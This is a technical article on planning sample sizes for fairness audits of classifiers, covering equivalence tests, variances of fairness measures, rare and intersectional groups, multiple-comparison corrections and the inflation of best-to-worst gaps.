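An audit can show that a gap is smaller than some margin δ, though not that it is exactly zero. The method is called equivalence testing, and drug regulators adopted it to check that one drug works as well as another. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap is at least δ in one direction or the other, then tries to reject each possibility with a one-sided test. The model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in its own tail. The true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so a model whose gap is at least δ still has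 at most a 5% chance of passing.

If the true gap is zero, the number of items per group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)²(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/δ².

The power term rises from 0.84 to 1.282 because a fair model can fail by bad luck at either limit, and the 20% chance of failure has to cover both. With 90% accuracy in each group and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 617 items per group. It also reproduces a worked example from UC Davis Health, in which two drugs with success rates of 85% need 219 patients each for a 10-point margin. Lakens notes that equivalence tests usually need slightly more items than ordinary tests. The equivalence test here needs fewer, 617 rather than 683, only because both groups are 90% accurate, which lowers the variance.

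Assuming a true gap of exactly zero is optimistic. If the true gap d is 2 points, it is only 3 points from the 5-point margin δ, so the auditor divides by (δ − d)² instead of δ². The power term goes back to 0.84, since a model with a gap in one direction will almost never fail the test at the opposite limit.

| True gap | Items per group to show that it is within 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 617 |
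| 2 points | 1,344 |
| 3 points | 3,140 |
| 4 points | 13,009 |

Some tools, including the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* and Zarathu's published code, still use 1.282 when the gap isn't zero. That would give 1,862 items for a gap of 2 points, which is more than necessary.

Assuming a zero gap is the more dangerous error. With 617 items per group, a classifier with a true gap of 2 points would pass only about half the time, even though that gap is well within the margin. According to the *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, equivalence trials most often fail because researchers plan for no difference when they expect one.

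An auditor who only needs to show that the model is not much less accurate on group B can drop one of the two tests. The remaining test requires 446 items per group if the model is equally accurate on both groups.

The margin should come from a judgment about harm or from a rule. Huang and Hooker take one of their margins from Colorado's draft insurance regulation, which uses a 5% difference in price. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. In a fairness audit this would be perverse, because an auditor who collected fewer items would accept a larger gap.

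They also give inconclusive results a formal third verdict, "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. A model fails only if the interval lies entirely outside the margins. The lender's original audit had a 90% interval from −1.8 to 17.8 points, so with a 5-point margin its verdict would be insufficient information.

A gap can also be both statistically significant and acceptable. With 10,000 items per group and measured accuracies of 90% and 88%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 points. The auditor can report that the classifier is less accurate for group B and that the difference is within the margin.

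### Who should have to prove it

In an ordinary test, the auditor assumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, whereas in an equivalence test the auditor starts by assuming that it is unfair. Singh and colleagues consider the ordinary test suitable for external audits, because rejecting its assumption lets the auditor conclude that the model is unfair. They suggest that internal auditors might prefer an equivalence test, because a company checking its own model wants to be able to conclude that it is fair.

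This gives companies a reason to withhold data from external auditors. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law requires the audits to be statistically significant but doesn't specify which hypothesis they should test. If the auditor presumes compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can. And if a tool is fair, no amount of data will produce a significant result that confirms it, because a significant result can only reject a presumption.

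The company's incentive to supply more items depends on what the auditor presumes, just as much as it does with accuracy thresholds. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the classifier is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for the other. If the auditor presumes fairness, a one-sided test with 100 items per group would detect the unfairness only about 26% of the time. If the auditor presumes unfairness instead, no classifier with accuracies near 90% could pass with 100 items per group, because even a measured gap of zero would have a 90% interval of plus or minus 7 points, which extends beyond the tolerance. Passing becomes possible only at about 195 items per group, so the company has a strong reason to supply more.

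Huang and Hooker conclude that regulators should place the burden on the firm. That seems right when the firm holds the data or can afford to collect it. It would be a poor rule for a journalist with a few hundred test cases, because the journalist could then call almost any model unfair by running a small audit. Cen and Alur leave the choice open and say it may vary with context. The verdict of insufficient information reduces the problem, as long as it leads to more data collection rather than a penalty or a pass without comment.

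### A null result with limits on it

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that language models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and they report a null result that depends on equivalence tests.

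The study gave each of 12 fictitious profiles per field 40 different names that signal race and gender, for a total of 480 applications per field. Five language models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked candidates in sets of four. This took 40,726 requests in all. The tasks had no correct answers, so the gaps are differences in treatment rather than in accuracy.

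None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The main one tested whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the published one, so the result alone is weak evidence against a reversal.

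The equivalence margins equal the effects in the earlier benchmark, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The 90% interval ended at 0.084, just inside the 0.090 margin. Black applicants may therefore have a small advantage, but it is probably smaller than the one in the earlier benchmark.

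The ranking test was too imprecise at first, with a minimum detectable gap of 0.251 positions, nearly four times the margin. Adding 600 sets of candidates to the original 150 narrowed the 95% interval from between −0.090 and 0.134 to between −0.044 and 0.060. The 90% interval then ended at 0.052, inside the margin. The auditors disclose that they decided on this extension after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result somewhat less secure than one from a sample size fixed in advance. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable gaps for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the audit could not rule out a penalty of the published size there.

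These margins come from another study's findings, not from a judgment about harm. The tests can show that an effect is smaller than the published one, but a smaller effect might still matter to an applicant.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities in the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The method therefore works for large disparities, but this check doesn't show that it can find ones as small as those in dispute.

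For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the audit could detect a much smaller gap than the two-group formula would suggest. It had 600 decisions for Black names and 600 for white names, and the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. If the two groups had consisted of independent applicants, the minimum detectable gap would have been about 8 percentage points. In the audit it was 0.47 points, because every profile appeared under names from both groups, so differences between the profiles largely canceled out.

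The audit's own design affected its rankings. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects ran from −0.167 to 0.057, which includes zero, so the audit had too little data to establish which was larger.

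## Why do some fairness measures and rare groups need more items?

The 683 items per group in the last section are enough to detect a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy, and every item counts toward accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of good payers that the lender's model approves, so only good payers count toward it. To detect a difference between true positive rates of 90% and 85%, the auditor needs 683 good payers per group, rather than 683 applicants of any kind.

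True positive rates are measured only on positive items, so the total number of items needed is the number of positive items needed divided by the base rate. If an audit needs 683 positive items per group and 10% of each group's items are positive, it needs 6,830 items per group. Detecting a gap of the same size in false positive rates takes only 759 items per group, because that measure uses the 90% of items that are negative. Equalized odds compares both rates, so auditing it takes 6,830 items per group.

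Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, calculated how many patients it takes to show that a medical model has similar true positive rates in two groups. They assumed a rate of 75% in both groups, put a quarter of the patients in the disadvantaged group and counted the rates as similar if their ratio was between 0.80 and 1.25. This margin is generous, since rates of 60% in one group and 75% in the other would count as similar.

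| Base rate | Total patients for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 600 |
| 25% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 3,100 |
| 1% | 30,700 |

Each of these totals works out to about 75 to 78 positives in the disadvantaged group (the total times the group's one-quarter share times the base rate). When the base rate is lower, an audit must include more patients to reach that number.

A large dataset can therefore contain very little information about a true positive rate. In the synthetic data of Roy and colleagues, the smallest racial group had only about nine positives on average, so the minimum detectable gap for race was 60 percentage points. For food security, the smaller group had 123 positives, and the minimum detectable gap was 16 points. The measured gap was larger for race (27 points) than for food security (19 points), but the race gap was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the food security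 gap was significant for all 16.

### The variance of each measure

The two-group formula works for any of these measures if the auditor uses the variance for that measure. In the table below, π is the group's base rate and s is its selection rate. The last two columns use the lender's original results.

| Measure | Variance per item | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | a(1 − a) | 0.056 | 0.120 |
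| Selection rate (s) | s(1 − s) | 0.244 | 0.224 |
| True positive rate (t) | t(1 − t)/π | 0.119 | 0.469 |
| True negative rate (u) | u(1 − u)/(1 − π) | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Positive predictive value (v) | v(1 − v)/s | 0.205 | 0.305 |
| Negative predictive value (w) | w(1 − w)/(1 − s) | 0.057 | 0.195 |

The true negative rate is 100% minus the false positive rate, so the two have the same variance. With 50 items per group, the lender's 20-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of 21 points, so the true gap could be zero.

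The predictive values need a proper derivation, because the table of variances in Singh and colleagues appears to be wrong for them. Give each item a score of 1 − v if the model predicted positive and was right, −v if it predicted positive and was wrong, and 0 if it predicted negative. The first case has probability sv and the second s(1 − v). The average score is therefore zero, and the average squared score, which is the variance, is

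sv(1 − v)² + s(1 − v)v² = sv(1 − v).

The error in the measured predictive value equals the sample's average score divided by the share of items the model predicted positive. In a large sample, that share is close to s. Dividing by s divides the variance by s², which leaves v(1 − v)/s. The same argument with the negative predictions gives w(1 − w)/(1 − s).

Singh and colleagues use the right denominators but put the true positive rate in place of v and the true negative rate in place of w. For the lender's positive predictive value, that would give a variance of 0.11 instead of 0.21 for group A, and 0.55 instead of 0.31 for group B. Whittle and colleagues' standard errors agree with the derivation here.

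Their COVID-19 example also shows how much depends on the cut-off at which a model starts predicting "positive". The 933 patients for the negative predictive value were for a cut-off of 10% risk, at which the model predicted a negative outcome for only about 9% of patients. Raising the cut-off to 30% reduced that requirement to 614 but increased the one for the true positive rate from 42 to 413. (The 42 is not a number to rely on. Only about 19 of those patients would deteriorate, and with a true positive rate of 98.8% the study would probably see no missed cases at all.)

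The selection rate has a high variance when it is near one half, so detecting a 5-point gap between 40% and 35% takes about 1,470 people per group, roughly twice the 683 needed for accuracy. But Singh and colleagues point out that measuring the selection rate doesn't require true labels. The larger audit may therefore be much cheaper where labels are expensive.

An auditor comparing predictive values can save on labels in a similar way, by running the model on everyone first and paying for labels only where it predicted positive. Then 683 labels per group would be enough to detect a gap between predictive values of 90% and 85%, however low the selection rate. This doesn't work for the true positive rate, because the auditor can't tell which items are actually positive before labeling them, unless outcomes are already on record, as in the lender's repayment histories.

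All of this assumes that the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's. A true positive rate of 75% is the same as a false negative rate of 25%, and a difference between groups takes the same number of items to detect in either form. A ratio can take many more items in one form than in the other. With a quarter of the patients positive, Watson and colleagues needed 1,230 patients to show that the ratio of true positive rates was between 0.80 and 1.25, but 11,067 to show the same for false negative rates. If one group's true positive rate is 75%, those limits allow the other's to be anywhere from 60% to 94%, but for the corresponding false negative rate of 25%, they allow only 20% to 31%. A difference in percentage points seems safer, because an auditor can't reduce the number of items needed by switching from one rate to the other.

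### When one group is rare

So far both groups have supplied the same number of items. If the auditor instead samples at random from a population in which group B is 7%, getting 6,830 items from group B requires a total sample of about 97,600. Only 0.7% of that sample would be positives from group B.

That draw is larger than it needs to be, though. It would include over 90,000 items from group A, whose true positive rate the auditor would then know almost exactly, and the audit's power would be about 95%. For 80% power, about 60,200 items are enough. The total depends on group B's share as follows, for rates of 90% in group A and 85% in group B:

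| Group B's share of items | Total items, accuracy gap | Total items, gap in true positive rates (base rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,366 | 13,700 |
| 25% | 1,978 | 19,800 |
| 10% | 4,317 | 43,200 |
| 7% | 6,023 | 60,200 |
| 2% | 20,303 | 203,000 |

Extra items from group A can replace only some of the items from group B. Even if the auditor knew group A's accuracy perfectly, the audit would still need 401 items from group B, because the estimate of group B's accuracy has its own sampling error.

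Watson and colleagues describe a comparison of AI models that detect a mutation in lung cancer from pathology slides, where both kinds of rarity apply. Of the 1,465 patients, 6.1% had Asian ancestry and about a quarter had the mutation. If the mutation was equally common in both groups, only about 22 patients had both Asian ancestry and the mutation. Watson and colleagues calculated that the study had high power to show that true negative rates and predictive values were similar across the groups, but not to show that true positive rates were.

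The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor decides in advance how many items to draw from each group. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing randomized data releases, simulated an audit that had to confirm that a group's error rate was below 10%. The group made up 2% of the population, and its true error rate was 4%. A random sample of 2,500 records contained about 50 from the group and gave the audit 9% power, while a stratified sample of 500 records, half of them from the group, gave it 97% power.

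### How to divide the items between groups

With a fixed total, the split that minimizes the standard error of the gap is called Neyman allocation. It draws from each group in proportion to its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance per item. The reason is that the variance of the gap is σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B, and the best split is the one at which moving an item from one group to the other no longer helps. The total then becomes

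n = ((z₁ + z₂)(σ_A + σ_B)/d)².

If accuracy is 90% in group A and 85% in group B, the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.357, so group B gets 54% of the items. This split needs 1,356 items in total, compared with 1,366 for equal groups, so it is hardly worth using.

Neyman allocation may not give the most power. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, object that the argument for it relies on a bell-curve approximation far out in the tails, where the approximation is poor. They prove that the best split approaches half and half as the gap between two proportions shrinks. For success rates of 70% and 90%, Neyman allocation puts 60% of the sample in the first group, while their large-sample calculation puts 53.5% there. In exact calculations with 500 patients in total, equal groups usually had slightly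 more power than Neyman allocation.

Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?*, argue for unequal groups when the variances are very different. In their simulated trial with a continuous outcome, one group's standard deviation was four times the other's. Equal groups gave 89.0% power, and a 1:4 split with more participants in the more variable group gave 96.4%. A 2:1 split with more participants in the less variable group reduced power to 76.2%. With a yes-or-no outcome and success rates of 30% and 5%, a 1:2 split raised power by only 1.5 percentage points over equal groups.

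These results are compatible, and for accuracy Azriel and colleagues are the better guide. Two accuracies that are close together have similar variances, so the groups should have about the same number of items. The variance of the true positive rate also depends on the base rate, which can differ between groups even when the model treats them identically. If 40% of group A's items and 10% of group B's are positive, and the true positive rates are about the same, group B's standard deviation is twice group A's. Neyman allocation would then draw twice as many items from group B as from group A, and equal groups would need 11% more items in total for the same precision. Avoiding that increase is worthwhile if labels are expensive, but it is small compared with the increase from leaving a rare group at its natural share.

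Neyman allocation also requires the auditor to know the standard deviations before the audit, so *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) treats it as an unrealistic benchmark for practical methods. A pilot can supply estimates, but Singh and colleagues warn that letting pilot results determine the main sample can bias the estimated gap, and they recommend combining the estimates from the pilot and the main sample. An auditor without good estimates of the standard deviations can draw equal numbers from each group and lose little precision.

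### What stratified sampling requires

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels an audit needs, but the auditor has to know each person's group before choosing whose cases to label. That takes almost no work if the records include group membership. Otherwise someone has to ask, and *ProxyGuard* estimates that finding 500 members of a 2% group may mean screening about 25,000 people. An auditor who learns a person's group only along with the label can't stratify and has to label the full random sample.

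A stratified sample that draws equally from each group also overrepresents the smaller group, so its unweighted average is the wrong estimate of overall accuracy. If group B is 7% of applicants and the auditor draws 683 people from each group, a model that is 90% accurate on group A and 85% accurate on group B gets 87.5% of the sample right. Weighting each group by its share of applicants gives the model's accuracy in the population, which is 0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 85%, or 89.65%.

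The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection. In this example, each person from group A represents about 136 applicants and each person from group B represents about 10, and the weighted average is 89.65%. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies this estimator to tests of image classifiers.

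The correction widens the margin of error for overall accuracy to 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 1,366 people. Half the sample comes from 7% of the population, which suits measuring the gap but is inefficient for measuring overall accuracy. An auditor who needs both should calculate the sample size each requires before drawing the sample.

### The census income example

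The total of 855 items in the last section comes from an example in which Singh and colleagues audit a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on a random 70% of their data from the American Community Survey, which covers a representative sample of US households, and measured its performance on the remaining 30%. They compared white people with Black people, who made up 2,562 of the 38,869 records, or 6.6%.

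For each of five measures, they treated the gap on the test data as the true gap and calculated how many items in total they would need to detect it with 80% power, a 5% significance level, no tolerance and Neyman allocation. The last column below shows each total rescaled to a gap of 5 points.

| Measure | Gap in the test data | Total items reported | Total for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9.3 points | 855 | about 3,000 |
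| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 | about 6,700 |
| True negative rate | 3 points | 6,540 | about 2,400 |
| Positive predictive value | 6 points | 4,364 | about 6,300 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.3 points | 846,671 | about 3,000 |

The reported totals differ by a factor of almost 1,000, but nearly all of that comes from the size of the gaps. When the gaps are equal, the most demanding measure needs less than three times as many items as the least demanding. (The last column is rough because the published gaps are rounded. If the 3-point gap was really 2.5 or 3.5 points, the 2,400 becomes 1,600 or 3,200.)

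For gaps of equal size, the true negative rate takes fewer items to audit than the true positive rate. Its reported total is much higher because its gap happened to be smaller. The total for the true positive rate is 1.6 times that for the selection rate, which Singh and colleagues attribute mainly to the true positive rate's higher variance. The ratio would be about 2.3 if the gaps were equal, but the larger gap in true positive rates lowered it.

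The two predictive-value totals also seem to come from the incorrect variance formula. Putting the published rates into that formula gives about 4,300 for the positive predictive value, close to the reported 4,364. The correct formula requires the predictive values, which the paper doesn't give, so both totals are best treated as rough estimates.

Detecting a gap of 0.3 points would take 846,671 items, about 22 times the whole dataset. Collecting that many would not be worthwhile, because a gap that small probably harms nobody. Singh and colleagues say the numbers are only meant to illustrate the formula, and a real audit would use the smallest gap that matters instead.

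The totals also assume that the auditor can sample the groups in nearly equal numbers. For the selection rate, the standard deviations are 0.476 for Black people and 0.496 for white people, so Neyman allocation draws 49% of the 855 items from Black people. If the auditor sampled without regard to group, Black people would make up only 6.6% of the sample, and the total would rise to about 3,350.

For the true negative rate, even stratified sampling would not have been enough. Splitting 6,540 items about equally between the two groups would require about 3,270 Black people. The dataset contains fewer than that, and the model had already trained on about 70% of them.

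## How do additional groups multiply the requirement?

An audit that compares two groups can miss unfairness inside them. Suppose the lender's classifier is 95% accurate for young women and older men but 85% accurate for older women and young men, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. Accuracy is then 90% for women, men, the young and the old. The auditor will find the 10-point gap only by testing the four groups defined by sex and age together. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study of models that read chest X-rays, in which underdiagnosis was most common in groups that combined several minority attributes.

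Auditing cells takes more items because every cell needs its own items, the rarest cell may be very rare, and more comparisons call for a stricter significance level. The stricter level usually adds the fewest items.

### An audit of 30 cells

Suppose the lender's auditor divides applicants into 30 cells by sex, five ethnic groups and three age bands, and compares 29 of the cells with the remaining one, the reference cell. The auditor again wants to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power.

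At the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs 683 items, as in the two-group audit. Thirty cells therefore need 20,490 items, compared with 1,366 for two groups.

But if the classifier is equally accurate in every cell, 29 tests at the 5% level will produce 1.45 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 77%. Because all 29 comparisons use the same reference cell, false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance is about 50%, which is still far too high.

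The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so with 29 tests at 5%/29, or 0.17%, it stays at or below 5%. The stricter level raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.134, and the requirement becomes

(3.134 + 0.842)² × 0.2175/0.05²,

which is about 1,375 items per cell, or 41,000 in all.

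That total applies to stratified sampling, with the same number of items from every cell. In a random draw, the total depends on the rarest cell, and cells quickly become rare because combining attributes multiplies their shares. If half of applicants are women, 5% belong to the smallest ethnic group and 20% are in the oldest age band, then only 0.5% are in all three, assuming the attributes are unrelated. To get 1,375 items from that cell, the auditor has to draw about 275,000.

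| Audit | Multiplier | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | | 1,366 |
| 30 cells, no correction | × 15 | 20,490 |
| 30 cells, Bonferroni correction | × 2.0 | about 41,000 |
| The same, from a random draw with a rarest cell of 0.5% | × 6.7 | about 275,000 |

The last total is about 200 times the first, and the correction accounts for only a factor of two. If the audit compared true positive rates and the base rate were 10%, every total in the table would be ten times larger.

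### More comparisons cost little, more cells cost a lot

The correction stays cheap even when the number of comparisons is very large.

| Comparisons | Items per cell | Relative to one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1,159 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1,626 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2,087 | 3.1 |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only about 470 items per cell, because the tails of the bell curve thin out so fast that a slightly higher cut-off makes false alarms ten times rarer.

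An auditor who has already sampled 30 cells can therefore make more comparisons with a modest increase in items per cell. Correcting for 29 comparisons requires 1,375 items per cell, and comparing every cell with every other, which makes 435 comparisons, requires about 1,920. Adding all the broader groups, such as women, or women in the youngest age band, brings the number of groups to 71. Those groups are made up of cells already sampled, so they need no items of their own, but correcting for 71 comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,560 items per cell.

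Adding another attribute increases the requirement much more. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. Crossing them all gives 2,520 cells. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting the 5-point gap would take about 2,270 items per cell, or 5.7 million in total. Without the correction, it would still take 1.7 million. The paper also objects that there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Statistics can't determine that point, so the labeling budget usually sets the limit.

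The 80% power in these calculations is the chance of detecting one particular bad cell. If three cells are each 5 points worse than the reference, an audit with 1,375 items per cell would find all three only about 59% of the time. An auditor who needs to find every bad cell has to plan for higher power in each comparison.

### A larger reference cell

The audit needs fewer items in total if the reference cell is larger than the others, because an extra item there improves all 29 comparisons, while an extra item in any other cell improves only one. With k comparisons and equal variances, the total is smallest when the reference cell is √k times as large as each of the others. For 29 comparisons that ratio is 5.4, but the reference cell's scores vary less because its accuracy is higher, which lowers the best ratio to about 4.5. The audit then needs about 4,200 items from the reference cell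 and 930 from each of the others, for a total of about 31,000, a quarter less than with equal cells.

A random draw often includes a large reference cell. If that cell holds 10% of applicants, the rarest cell needs only about 835 items, which reduces the required draw from 275,000 items to 167,000.

The auditor could also compare each cell with the classifier's overall accuracy, which all the items help to estimate. Roughly 810 items per cell would then be enough, or about 24,000 in all. This comparison measures a slightly different gap. The overall figure includes the badly served cells, so it understates how far they are behind the best-served ones.

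### Any false alarm, or a share of false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false claim, which is stricter than necessary for some audits. If an auditor flags ten cells for further investigation and one turns out to be fine, the audit has wasted some effort but is still useful.

The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are false, averaged over many audits. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/29 of the chosen rate, the next with 2/29, and so on. The auditor then flags the cell with the last P value at or below its limit, and every cell with a smaller P value. With a rate of 10%, the limit is 0.34% if one cell is flagged and 2.1% if six are.

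How many items this saves depends on how many cells are worse than the reference. If seven of the 29 cells are 5 points worse, about 865 items per cell give each of those seven an 80% chance of being flagged, for a total of roughly 26,000 items. If only one cell is worse, it takes about 1,230 items per cell, the same as with a Bonferroni correction at the 10% level.

Cherian and Candès recommend controlling the false discovery rate when an audit flags problems, and the chance of any error when it certifies groups as adequately served. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. That seems right when a flag leads to a closer look, since a wrongly certified group may not be checked again. It is less convincing when a flag leads directly to a fine. Tang and colleagues point out that falsely declaring a violation can have regulatory and organizational consequences. Their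 strict test for violations can be combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, but a regulator who penalizes a company for each flagged group should probably control the chance of any false claim instead.

The false discovery rate is also only an average across audits. If no cell is really worse, every flag is false, so a rate of 10% means one in ten such audits will flag at least one cell.

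Suppose the auditor issues a single certificate for the whole model, rather than a list of certified groups, and does so only if equivalence tests show that all 29 cells are within 5 points of the reference. If one cell is beyond that limit, the classifier can pass only if the test for that cell wrongly puts it within the limit, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The significance level therefore needs no correction. But a fair classifier can fail by chance in any of the 29 cells, so the audit needs more items to keep its power. For a classifier that is 90% accurate in every cell, about 1,360 items per cell are enough for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 617 in an audit of two groups. The search for a bad cell needs about as many items, though for a different reason.

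### Bounds that hold for every group at once

The Bonferroni correction ignores the overlap between groups, and it doesn't work for an infinite collection of groups, such as every possible age range. Cherian and Candès avoid both problems by calculating a confidence bound for each group so that all the bounds hold at once with, say, 95% probability. An auditor can then check the bound for any group in the collection, even one chosen after seeing the results.

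Their method uses the bootstrap to resample the audit's items hundreds of times, each time recording the largest change in any group's result from its original value. It sets the margins using the 95th percentile of those changes. The results of groups that share many people move together, so adding such groups widens the margins less than adding separate groups would.

Small groups' results fluctuate so much that they would determine the margin for every group, so the method first scales down each group's fluctuations according to its share of the items. In the simplest version, this makes a group's margin inversely proportional to the square of its share. A group with 5% of the items would get a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 50%, whereas ordinary sampling error would make it only about three times as wide.

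Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the margins to follow ordinary sampling error for all groups above a chosen size, which they set at 1% of the items. Below that size, halving a group's share still quadruples its margin. In a random draw for the 30-cell audit, the rarest cell (0.5%) would fall below the threshold unless the auditor chose a lower one.

One simulation used such bounds to certify ranges of a variable in which a model's error was below a limit. With 400 items, the rescaled bounds certified 43% of the ranges where the error was in fact below the limit, and the simple bounds certified 15%. With 1,600 items, they certified 74% and 38%. But the guarantee holds only for large samples. With 200 items, the rescaled 90% bounds were all correct in only 81% of runs.

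Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, using the records of 6,781 defendants. They looked at 48 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age, and controlled the false discovery rate at 10%. The audit flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. For positive predictive values at least 5 points below average, it flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these three groups contains the next, so the flags may reflect a single problem among young white women.

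Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a formula. To test a possible set of gaps, their method weights the items so that the measured gaps match that set, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The more unequal the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against those gaps. In large samples, the resulting statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose shape depends only on the number of groups, so the auditor can look up the cut-off in a table.

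This makes the calculation more accurate and faster. In simulations with 8,000 items and two groups, the 95% regions contained the true gaps 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap. With 4,000 items and ten groups, the simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with the new method and about two seconds with a simplified version of it. The simplified version was less reliable in small samples. With 2,000 items and ten groups, its regions contained the true gaps 91% of the time. The comparison used only the simple bootstrap, without the rescaling that Cherian and Candès recommend.

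The method doesn't reduce the number of items much, and it applies in fewer cases than the bootstrap. It needs a finite list of groups, none of them too small, and its guarantee on false flags covers only groups that don't overlap. Its joint test adds up the evidence from all groups, which helps when many groups are slightly worse. But if only one of 30 groups is worse, the joint test needs about one and a half times as many items as a Bonferroni correction.

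A more serious problem is that the procedure declares a model fair whenever the joint test is not significant, which repeats the mistake of treating a lack of evidence as evidence of fairness. With 50 items per cell, it would certify a model roughly four times in five even if the model were 15 points less accurate in one of 30 cells. An auditor can still use the confidence region, but should certify the model only if the whole region lies within the tolerance.

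### Why the largest gap is too large

Many audits skip the individual tests and report the gap between the best and worst groups. With many small groups, this gap is badly inflated.

Suppose the lender's classifier is exactly 90% accurate in all 30 cells, and the auditor tests 50 items from each. On average, the highest cell score will be 97.5% and the lowest 80.6%, a gap of 17 points even though the cells don't differ in true accuracy. Even with 1,375 items per cell, the largest gap will average 3.3 points. Each cell's score is right on average, but the highest and lowest scores are the ones that chance has raised and lowered the most.

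*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarizing differences across groups, including the gap and ratio between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean. In simulations of 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures exaggerated the true differences. The exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. If a classifier is 90% accurate for every group, the measured gap between the best and worst groups on 5,000 items would average about 2 points with 5 groups and 21 points with 100.

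An auditor who compares attributes by their largest gaps will therefore tend to conclude that the model is least fair on whichever attribute has the most categories. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a model could look less fair by language, with 40 groups, than by age, with 15, even if its true performance varied equally across both.

Their remedy is to measure the variance of accuracy across groups, because the exaggeration in that measure has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' scores. In the example with 50 items per cell, each standard error is 4.2 points, so the measured variance will average 18 squared points even if the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average estimated squared standard error removes the excess.

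Bootstrap intervals need a further correction because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. In a simulation with 100 groups and no true differences, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance between groups, which was zero. Correcting for only one source of noise didn't help, but correcting for both raised coverage above 99%.

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on US census data and measured how its true positive rate varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences for both, but the corrected intervals included zero. The data contained 48,842 people, but the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set and the smallest age group 0.1%.

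A corrected variance describes how uneven a model's performance is overall, but it doesn't identify the worst-off group. To find that group, the auditor still needs enough items in each cell, although statistical models that share information across cells can reduce that number. Dropping the smallest cells would also reduce the exaggeration, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalize the people in them.

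### Groups found by searching the data

Instead of listing the groups in advance, an auditor can use software to search the data for groups with high error rates, which may reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But a search can cover thousands of groups, and chance will usually account for part of the largest error-rate gap it finds.

In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) tested the search program SliceLine on simulated data in which the model worked equally well for everyone. At a setting chosen for sensitivity, SliceLine reported a problem group in 94% of datasets with 100 items, 26% of those with 500 and 3% of those with 1,000. At its default setting, it found nothing even when there was a real difference.

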